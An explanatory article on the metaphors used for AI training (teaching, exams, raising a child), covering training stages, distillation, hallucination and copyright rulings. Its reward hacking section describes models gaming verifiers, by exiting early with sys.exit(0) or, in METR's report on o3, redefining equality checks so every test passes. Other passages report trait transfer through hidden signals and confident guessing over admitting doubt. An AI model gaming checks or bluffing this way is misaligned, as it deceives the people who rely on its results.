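# Metaphors for AI Training in Industry Writing and Their Effects

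## How models are trained and how metaphors describe it

People who build AI systems describe training, the process that turns a file of random numbers into a working model, largely in words borrowed from human life. They say they teach a model, grade it, raise it or let it improve itself, and journalists repeat these words. Some of the words have become jargon that nobody hears as a comparison any more, but others lead readers, rightly or wrongly, to expect things of the finished system. Judging which expectations are right requires a working knowledge of training and some idea of how metaphors function.

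### Three stages of training

A language model is a very large formula. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training changes the adjustable numbers in the formula, which are called weights. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller and a larger version of the model. The figures here are for the larger one, which has 32 billion weights.

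Pretraining comes first. What goes in is text, including web pages and academic papers, about 5.5 trillion tokens of it in the main run. At each position the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a number known as the loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it predicts poorly. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) converts the average losses of two sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, back into probabilities. The smaller model's loss of 1.97 corresponds to roughly a 14% chance on the right token, and the larger model's loss of 1.73 corresponds to 17.7%. After computing the loss, the program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower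 it, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process, usually for millions of tokens at a time, until the planned text runs out.

The product is a base model, which does little except continue text. Verma (2026) gives the standard example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", the model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

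Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with a good response. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but computes it on the tokens of the response. The weights change by the same rule, in much smaller steps. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that, for one model with 8 billion weights, the step size peaked at 0.0003 in pretraining and fell to 0.000005 for fine-tuning on 4.8 million examples, then to 0.000001 for the last stage. The Olmo developers followed fine-tuning with preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts the model towards the better one.

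In reinforcement learning, the model receives prompts without answers and generates several complete attempts at each. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the attempts. For a coding task, the verifier usually runs the code against tests. The score is the reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers disagree about how much new ability this adds. In Verma's own small-scale runs, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. This looks more like the model giving good answers more reliably than learning new ones.

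The stages take very unequal amounts of time. Ettinger and colleagues count roughly 56 days for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, of which about 47 went to pretraining and two shorter runs that extended it. All the stages that used a demonstrator or a grader took place in the other nine days.

### Reward hacking

The checks a verifier runs can differ from what its designers wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a very simple coding example, in which the task is to write a function that reports whether one list contains another. The verifier runs the function through a few tests and marks the code wrong if any test raises an error. One response is a function that only calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program immediately with a status code for success. Because the program ends before any test can fail,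 the verifier records a pass. If this happens during reinforcement learning, the update makes similar responses more likely.

Such a gap between score and task can go unnoticed for a long time. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Definitions of the term differ in how much they present the model as an actor. NIST, the US government's standards institute, writes of models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward", wording that could also describe water finding a crack. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for the behaviour, describes an agent that "optimizes a reward signal, at the expense of the designer's intent", which presents the model as one party acting against another.

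Writers also stretch the term to cover tests that a model takes after training is over. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies it to a test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code that redefined the equality check, so that the scoring program found every comparison true. METR acknowledges in a footnote that the model received no reward for its score there. The result was evidence about earlier training, in which similar tricks had presumably scored well, leading the model to use them again in the test.

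### What a metaphor carries over

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. In "the model learned to code", the target is a change in a model's weights and the source is a person learning to program. People who hear the metaphor apply some of what they know about the source to the target, and some of that knowledge fits. The system could not produce working programs at first, but after something like practice, it can. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a later version of the same model, scores 91.5% on HumanEvalPlus, a set of short programming exercises.

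The phrase "learned to code" also implies things that the speaker never states. A person who has learned to code can usually explain why a program works, tell a real fix from a faked one, and use the skill on a job that no exercise covered. The hearer would be surprised to find these implied conclusions false. `sys.exit(0)` is surprising for this reason. A human programmer who submitted it would be joking or cheating, and someone who has heard "learned to code" has no other explanation ready.

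In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that if a machine had learned in the human sense, we would expect it to use what it had learned in different contexts. Machine-learning researchers had an entire subfield, transfer learning, because machines so often could not do this. Systems have changed a great deal since then. The same Olmo model that does well on short exercises also scores 83.3% on the coding test LiveCodeBench and 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems. So the implied conclusion that a model can apply what it has learned to new jobs may be largely true now, though it was mostly false five years ago. The evidence for it comes from test results, not from the word "learned".

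Verma's book describes a project that fine-tuned a model on thousands of records of people using a search engine, many of whom looked at thin results and searched again with a better query. The model's output came to look just like the records, but when given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. "It learned to search" would have been a natural summary of the training, but anyone who relied on it would have expected the model to search again.

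Not every borrowed word has this effect. Barak recalls that from the 1700s a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate, and the machine was named after the worker it replaced. The metaphor is now dead, because people no longer apply ideas about the worker to the machine. Among engineers, "training" is mostly a dead metaphor too. A rough check is to replace the word with a description of the procedure and see whether any meaning is lost. "We trained the model for 47 days" can become "we ran weight updates for 47 days" without losing anything. "We are raising it" fails this check because no step of the procedure corresponds to raising. It is a live metaphor, and a hearer can keep drawing inferences from it, such as a childhood, parents with duties, and an adult who will one day leave home.

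"Learned" falls somewhere between a dead metaphor and a live one, and even careful technical prose shifts from dead metaphors to live ones. Verma sets out exactly which probabilities rise at each stage, but in the same chapter writes that reinforcement learning teaches "judgment" under a judge who "cannot be sweet-talked". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) correctly calls the reward a single number, but then describes it as "sent to the LLM". The number is used in the calculation that changes the weights, and the model does not receive it as a message.

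### The oldest warnings

*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) is an early criticism, from inside the field, of the names that AI researchers gave to parts of their programs, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A computer executes a loop the same way whatever its label, so the label changes only the programmer's opinion of the loop. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He called such labels wishful mnemonics. He proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding.

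Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* retells a related example, in which a program of the period might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second label G1073 leaves the stored information unchanged, but the program no longer seems to know anything about happiness. Similarly, replacing "the model learned to code" with "the updated weights give higher probability to programs that pass these tests" lets readers check which of their expectations the new wording still supports.

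Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the study of correct programming, objected to much more than names. In a 1983 note, *The fruits of misunderstanding*, he complained about descriptions of programs as "wanting" and "knowing" things. *On anthropomorphism in science* (Dijkstra, 1985), a lunchtime talk to philosophers, begins with a film of an amoeba dividing. When the last thread between the two halves broke, a hundred respectable scientists in the audience sighed with relief, because they had seen the two blots as individuals who wanted to get loose.

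He argued that explaining things in human terms does not help, because such explanations can fit any result. If stones fall because they want to reach the centre of the earth, and heavier stones want it more, then Galileo's finding that heavier stones fall no faster can be explained by saying that they are also lazier. Such explanations also do harm, because once we describe a thing in human terms we "lose our control over which human connotations we drag into the picture", which is the problem of implied conclusions. He saw a more specific harm for programmers. Someone who thinks of a program as a little person doing one thing after another will try to follow it step by step through more cases than anybody can check, when the reliable method is to reason about the program text as a mathematical object.

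This evidence is thin. Dijkstra gives examples, including an international group of computer scientists who, by his account, lost several years to a distinction between the "obligations" of an environment and the "responsibilities" of a component, but neither he nor McDermott measured anything. Dijkstra's alternative is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody wrote the 32 billion weights of Olmo 3 line by line, and no program text specifies what they do.

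### The case for human terms

McDermott himself accepted half of the defence. He thought that naming a routine after its purpose is liberating in ordinary programming, because the programmer knows how to achieve that purpose, but causes trouble when the name stands in for a method that nobody has yet. He also conceded at the end that most AI workers are responsible people who know the pitfalls. Wheeler (2013), a software specialist writing on his blog, points to research on beginners suggesting that understanding how mindlessly computers follow rules is key to learning to program. Good programmers therefore know this, and many of them use human terms anyway, which is a reason not to infer beliefs too quickly from vocabulary.

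Literal description can also leave out important information. By Barak's conversion of the loss figures, the larger GPT-3 was only slightly better than the smaller at guessing the next token, at 17.7% against 14%. But its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2%, against 9.2% for the smaller model. A reader who had only the loss figures would have missed this difference, while "the larger model can subtract" conveys it.

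Metaphors also give researchers ideas. Alan Turing based his abstract computing machine on a human clerk who works on squared paper and has a "state of mind". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) argues that the field should rely less on thinking of models in human terms, but credits this habit with helping to produce two major advances: fine-tuning on instructions, and prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Ibrahim and Cheng also think it has narrowed the range of methods researchers consider. For example, developers cut text into word-like pieces partly because that looks natural to people, though models that read raw bytes may cope better with misspellings.

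Ideas drawn from a metaphor still need testing. The comparison with human learning suggests that a model should gain a lot from a curriculum that runs from easy material to hard. Barak considers human learning a better metaphor for these systems than statistics, but as of 2023 had not seen a convincing demonstration of such a gain. The comparison is fairly safe when it yields a prediction that an experiment can disprove, and risky when people draw conclusions from it without noticing.

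Mitchell accepts that human terms may be shorthand among specialists, but argues that the shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can "unconsciously shape the way even AI experts think about their systems". She supports this with quotations, such as an IBM executive's boast that the company's Watson program could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The quotations show that people talk this way, but it would take other evidence to show that the talk changed anyone's judgement, especially an expert's. Any metaphor for training therefore raises three questions: which conclusions it implies, whether they are true of the procedure, and whether anyone acts on the false ones.

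## Training described as teaching a student

Engineers describe many parts of training with words from school. An old name for supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct answer, is "learning with a teacher", although the teacher is just the list of answers. Curriculum learning means presenting easy examples before hard ones. In AlgoMaster's *How LLMs are Actually Trained*, a newsletter article for engineers, fine-tuning "teaches a model how to follow instructions".

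A guide from PyTorch, an open-source library for training models, uses school terms to describe the aim of training a model to follow instructions: the model should "learn how to answer that question, not learn the question itself". In practice, the loss counts only the answer's tokens, though the question still affects their probabilities. The procedure has no step in which a person tells the model what an instruction is and why it should comply, though someone who hears that a model was taught to follow instructions may picture one.

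Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, developed the comparison more fully in a post that the blogger Limboy reproduces. He matches three kinds of textbook material to stages of training. Exposition corresponds to pretraining, and worked problems correspond to fine-tuning on ideal responses. Practice problems, which come with a final answer but usually no solution, correspond to reinforcement learning.

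This description accurately and concisely states what goes into each stage, but it is less accurate about how the model then learns from it. A student whose answer doesn't match the one in the back of the book looks for the step that went wrong. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form makes the whole of a high-scoring attempt more likely, including any bad step that happened not to spoil the answer. Karpathy also reverses the comparison when he tells the human reader of a textbook that "your brain is training on that data", which makes it unclear whether teaching is supposed to explain training or the other way around.

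### Distillation

The school comparison is most literal in distillation, where engineers call one model the teacher and another the student. They usually do this to make a small, cheap model behave like a large, expensive one. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Buciluă and colleagues, who fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models.

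Knowledge distillation got its present form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which calls its models "cumbersome" and "distilled" rather than teacher and student. It opens with an analogy to insects, which have one body for feeding as larvae and a different one for travelling and breeding. Other papers describe the method as teaching. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), which is about detecting pedestrians in images, uses the metaphor in its title, and *Knowledge Distillation via Weighted Ensemble of Teaching Assistants* (2022) extends it to assistants. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) introduces its formulas with the hope that the student will "imbibe some of this knowledge that the teacher has discovered".

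The formulas themselves are short. Take a network that sorts photographs into three classes, BMW, garbage truck and carrot, which are Hinton and colleagues' own examples. For each photograph the network computes a raw score z for every class, then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. The student's training then minimises a loss that compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both computed at the same temperature:

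loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ)

Suppose the teacher scores a photograph of a BMW 8, 4 and 0, and a half-trained student scores it 4, 0 and 4.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability at T = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Teacher's probability at T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student's score | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Student's probability at T = 4 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |
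| Effect of the update on the student's score | up | up | down |

At a temperature of 1, the teacher's output is almost the same as the bare label "BMW". It gives the photograph about 55 times more chance of showing a garbage truck than a carrot, but both probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss. At a temperature of 4, they are large enough to affect it. The student's loss is 1.11, and its minimum is 0.83, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

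The garbage truck column shows that the teacher's probabilities give the student information the correct label lacks. The label puts 100% on BMW, so training on it alone would lower the student's truck score. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises that score, because the teacher's network represents a BMW as somewhat similar to a truck. Researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge".

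Hinton and colleagues found that adding a second loss term for the correct label helps, computed at a temperature of 1 and with a much lower weight. Raising the temperature shrinks the updates from the first term by a factor of about T², so they multiply that term by T² (16 in the example) to keep the two in balance. They also show that at very high temperatures the method reduces to making the student's raw scores match the teacher's, after subtracting the average from each set, which bears little resemblance to a lesson.

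The teacher network does not explain its outputs to the student network. Its output for the photograph does not mention wheels, and the student has no way to request a reason for the truck's 24.5%. A schoolteacher who worked this way would hold up a picture, recite three percentages and move on to the next picture. The loss cannot show whether the student network ends up with anything that deserves to be called understanding, because two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, however different their internal computations are.

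Hinton and colleagues define "knowledge" as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, and in that sense the student does acquire the teacher's knowledge. Readers who take the word in its ordinary sense can be misled.

The method works well. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In speech recognition, a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models.

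### What the student picks up

People who think of training as schooling will rightly expect better material to produce a better model. Court records from the copyright cases discussed below show that companies take the quality of training material seriously. Anthropic's engineers compared the results of training on more, fewer and different books, and the company came to value text with "good writing" that "an editor would approve of". A witness for Meta testified that a model trained only on social media posts would be poor at writing computer code.

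The broad order of the training material matters, since developers train on general text first and on chosen examples afterwards. Barak noted that there is less evidence that moving from easy examples to hard ones helps.

The teaching metaphor also suggests that the teacher knows more than the student, which is often true. But *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes a variant called self-distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same design and the student can perform better. People outdo their teachers too, though usually by learning something elsewhere.

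The metaphor also creates a more consequential expectation, that harmless training material teaches harmless lessons. A parent can read a school's textbooks and, if they contain nothing harmful, conclude that the lessons are probably harmless. This inference fails for distillation, and Hinton and colleagues showed why in a mild case in 2015. They removed every picture of a 3 from the material used to train a student network, making 3, in their words, "a mythical digit that it has never seen". The student still classified about 87% of the 3s in the test correctly. Most of its mistakes occurred because the bias for the class, a fixed amount that the network adds to the score for 3, was much too low. After the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly.

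The information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for pictures of other digits. A 2 that looks a little like a 3 gets a slightly higher probability of being a 3, and over thousands of pictures this is enough for the student to learn roughly what a 3 looks like without being shown one. Someone checking the pictures for 3s would have found none and wrongly concluded that the student could not learn about 3s from them.

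This experiment also undermines the idea that a failed test shows ignorance. In a harsher version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s and got 47.3% of the whole test wrong. Lowering two of the network's biases, an adjustment with no equivalent in teaching a pupil, cut the error rate to 13.2%, so the first score badly understated what the network contained.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquired a trait of its teacher from number sequences unrelated to the trait. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing the same base model. Human teaching has no such condition, since a pupil does not need to begin as a copy of the teacher. This dependence suggests that the numbers carried something only a closely related network could pick up, and a person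 reading them for harmful content would have no reason to suspect it.

In the case of the 3s, Hinton and colleagues' student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which hold far more information than a label, and it gained a useful skill. The number sequences seem to hold much less information, yet the student picked up something from them that nobody had put there. They are the bigger worry for anyone screening training data, because much of today's training text is the output of other models.

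### The exam comparison

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, used the school comparison to explain hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* begins with students who guess on hard exam questions when they are unsure. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

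Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine were marked this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for an answer of "I don't know".

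They ask the reader to imagine two models that know exactly the same things. Model A says when it is unsure and never makes anything up, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher under this marking. So a higher score need not show more knowledge, just as a pass does not show understanding.

Here the comparison earns its keep, because schools had this problem first and some of them did something about it. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests for models should state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is then

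p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores −0.6 on average, and one with an 80% chance scores 0.2, so it pays to answer only in the second case.

Kalai and colleagues limit the comparison with students in two ways. They write that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", where inventing a birthday soon leads to embarrassment, while models are always in "test-taking" mode. They also use the exam only to explain why hallucinations persist after the later stages of training. They give a statistical explanation for the falsehoods that start in pretraining, before there is any exam to pass.

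It goes as follows. Any language model can double as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore be a good classifier. But for some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, there is no pattern to learn, and no classifier can do well on those it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

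rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

up to correction terms that are small in cases like birthdays. From a related result they conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even when every sentence in the training text is true. A diligent student with a flawless textbook would not be expected to invent a fifth of the dates, so the school comparison gives the wrong answer for pretraining.

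Even where the comparison applies, a student and a model can come to guess in different ways. The proof that guessing raises the score assumes a test-taker who knows how the marking works. A student who guesses has usually thought about the rules, but a model doesn't need to. If developers reward correct answers during reinforcement learning, or keep whichever version scores higher, guessing becomes more common without anyone deciding to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another way this can happen. The people whose preferences set the reward often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the scoring model trained on their choices favors the same answers. Both papers argue from incentives. Their results don't replace the experiment that the exam comparison calls for, which is to change the marking in a training run and see whether the hallucinations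 go away.

"Bluffing" also implies that the bluffer knows the answer is shaky. This is partly right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signals inside models that help to predict whether an answer is correct, but little of this information reaches the user. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models in its tests hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a question left out who or what it was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption. A student who answered such a question without remark would seem reckless or dishonest, but the simpler explanation for a model is that most of its training examples looked like confident answers to well-posed questions.

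### Schoolchildren in court

The school comparison has also come up in court, where it matters a good deal whether a model "reads" a book. US copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, which courts assess by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Lawyers and engineers had already noticed that they misunderstood each other. In *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) recall that legal scholars at the workshop took "pre-training" to mean preparing data before training. They describe "learn" and "memorize" as terms of art with technical definitions that "bear little resemblance to human mechanisms". An actor memorises a script on purpose, for example, whereas training treats the passages a model memorises the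 same way as the rest. Cooper and colleagues still defend imperfect metaphors, because seeing where one breaks down can clarify a person's thinking.

Two years later, the comparison appeared in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by three authors whose books the company had copied. The authors argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to train a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. In his *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that authors cannot forbid people to learn from their books, and that charging readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable".

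As a description of training, this comparison leaves out copying, which is what copyright law regulates. A person can read a book without making a copy. Alsup himself lists the copies that training required: a working copy, a cleaned copy, a copy converted into tokens, and the compressed copy that the authors said remained inside the finished model. Anthropic admitted that it made copies so often that even estimating the number would be impractical.

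His finding on the first factor, that the use was highly "transformative", probably does not depend on the comparison to a reader. He also describes training without metaphor, as mapping the statistical relationships between fragments of text, and repeatedly notes that the authors did not allege that Claude gave users any infringing text. If it had, he wrote, this would be a different case. He based his finding that Anthropic copied a reasonable amount on the volume of text that training requires and the absence of infringing output.

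The comparison with teaching does matter to Alsup's ruling on the fourth factor, though this is one factor of four and two others also favoured Anthropic. The authors predicted that models would produce an explosion of competing works, and Alsup assumed that they were right. He answered that their complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", and he cited an earlier case for the principle that copyright does not protect authors from competition. But the authors' point was that this competition is of a new kind. Alsup's comparison assumes that it is not, and he gives no separate reason for thinking the two alike.

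Alsup held that Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on that remaining issue. Comparing training to teaching schoolchildren did not help the company here, since a schoolchild also has to get books lawfully.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected the passage about schoolchildren. In his Kadrey v. Meta ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he called it an "inapt analogy". Teaching children to write, he wrote, is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. His objection concerns scale, so it would hold even if models learned exactly as children do. He kept much of the vocabulary,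 however, writing a few pages later that language models "learn to understand language" and that books are good for training their "memory".

Meta still won. Chhabria thought that flooding the market with similar works was potentially the winning argument, but the thirteen authors had barely made it and had offered no evidence for it. He limited the ruling to those thirteen people and said it did not make Meta's training lawful. Neither the analogy nor its rejection therefore affected the outcome, but the rejection did affect his view of future cases, in which he expected companies would often have to pay.

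Commentators disagreed about the comparison. *Judge Alsup*, from the technology news site Techdirt, endorsed the idea that training is equivalent to how people learn from earlier works. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from the rights-holders' group Copyright Alliance, called the comparison "absurd", citing the speed and scale of AI and its ability to memorise and regurgitate works. Meta's conduct gives the point about memorisation some support. The US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, notes that the company trained its models further to stop them from reproducing more than a certain amount of text. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) disputed Chhabria's prediction of market harm, on the ground that AI so far tends to enhance human creative work instead of replacing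 it. That disagreement is factual, and evidence about book sales, rather than a comparison with schoolchildren, could settle it.

The Copyright Office had considered the general question before either judge ruled. Its May 2025 report concluded that some uses of copyrighted work in training may be fair and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

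The Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* without deciding whether machines learn like people. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held on 29 September that Westlaw's summaries of points of law were original enough to protect, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose in order to compete directly.

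The Third Circuit ruling's reach is uncertain. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once. Alsup had made the same distinction in 2025, when the plaintiffs in Bartz cited the lower court's decision against Ross to argue that computers are not allowed to do everything people are. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

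## Training described as raising a child

Some people who build AI systems compare training to raising a child, a comparison older than the term "artificial intelligence". It goes further than the one in Judge Alsup's ruling, which was to teaching schoolchildren to write well, because adults raising a child also shape the child's values and decide how much freedom to allow.

### Turing's child machine

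Alan Turing compared training a machine to educating a child in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He guessed that a program able to play well would need at most about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Turing (1950) therefore suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, which he hoped would be far simpler, and then educating it.

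Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

Rewards and punishments would be part of the machine's education, and Turing defined them without assuming that the machine felt anything. A punishment signal made the events shortly before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal made the events that led up to it more likely. This is close to reinforcement learning today. Turing tried it on a small machine and taught it "a few things", but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

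Turing also argued that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of them allows. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". He wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as orders in a symbolic language.

Figures from modern training support Turing's point. The larger GPT-3's loss of 1.73 means that each token carried, on average, about 2.5 bits of information that the model had not predicted (1.73 divided by ln 2). A pass-or-fail verdict on a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, supplies at most one bit. Most of the information in training therefore comes through text, the "unemotional" channel.

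Turing's other reservation was that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". That is still true of developers. But his machine began with almost nothing and had a teacher from the start, while developers today usually try to give a model values only after pretraining, when it has already learned from a vast amount of text.

### Claude's upbringing

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document of more than 20,000 words about the character and values it wants them to have. The company writes that its relationship to Claude has "analogies to parents raising a child", and also to cases where humans raise other animals. The previous constitution was a list of principles. Many parents would recognise Anthropic's reason for the change, which is that models need to understand why people want them to behave in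 certain ways if they are to use good judgement in situations that no rule covers. The new constitution still has a few firm rules, and Lawfare, a publication about law and security, counts seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction.

*Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) discusses how the explaining works in practice. Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the constitution's main author. Some of the training only makes the model familiar with the text. For fine-tuning, a model writes conversations to which the constitution might apply, receives the full text, and reasons about what it would require. The results can serve as training examples. For reinforcement learning, a model receives the text and two or more responses and picks the response that best fits the text. Its choice determines the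 reward.

A model does much of the work that the metaphor assigns to the parent, such as writing examples and marking answers. People write the standard and design the process. The weight update makes responses that matched the standard more likely, whether or not an explanation convinced anyone. Giving reasons may still help, because the model that marks the answers can use them to judge unusual cases. Some experiments also suggest that training on explained values changes behaviour.

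In the podcast episode *The Philosopher Teaching AI to Be Good* (Offline with Jon Favreau, 2026), the host suggested that Askell's job was a bit like parenting. She agreed that it had "a kind of like parenting element" because models have very little information about themselves, even though they have more knowledge of physics than she does. Most of the text they train on was written before they existed. She has also compared the work to discovering that your six-year-old is a genius who will see through any attempt to bluff.

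Askell also limits the comparison. In Newcomer's interview *A New Kind of Entity*, she calls Claude "almost childlike" only because it is new to the world and has to work out what it is. In other respects, she describes it as "a very mature entity you don't want to talk down to". A human child grows up among examples of what it will become, whereas Claude's training text is full of people and science-fiction robots, and Askell thinks Claude is neither.

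Newcomer put a darker reading of the metaphor to Askell, in which a parent has so much control that the child adopts the parent's values. Developers do have far more influence than parents, who cannot choose every book a child reads, score thousands of its remarks or adjust its brain after each batch. Askell replied that training for total deference worries her more. A person who did whatever anyone told them would make her uneasy, and she suspects that the trait would generalise badly in a model. She is again reasoning from people to models. She may be right, since the model learned from human writing, but this is a prediction about a model's weights, and only tests can settle it.

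Journalists have taken the family language further. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that ridicules AI hype, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna read out a Vox article in which Claude was asked whether it wanted Askell to be proud of it. Claude said yes and added that this was a little uncomfortable to admit. "It's really uncomfortable to read, too," said Bender. In the Newcomer interview, Askell gives a good reason to be cautious about hearing a child's feelings in such an answer. Models that learned from human text will naturally talk as if they had human experiences, so Askell considers their reports much weaker evidence than people think.

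Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also uses the language of growing up. In the title of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, the adolescent is humanity, which is about to receive great power and may not be mature enough for it. Amodei compares Claude to a child in two other passages. He writes that Claude's constitution has "the vibe of a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood", and likens training on it to a child forming an identity by imitating characters in books. The comparison with books is closer to how he thinks training works, with pretraining supplying many humanlike "personas" and later training selecting among them. The comparison with a letter leaves out the scoring of responses. Unlike a dead parent, Anthropic can check whether responses follow the constitution and change the model's weights.

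### Mothers and food bills

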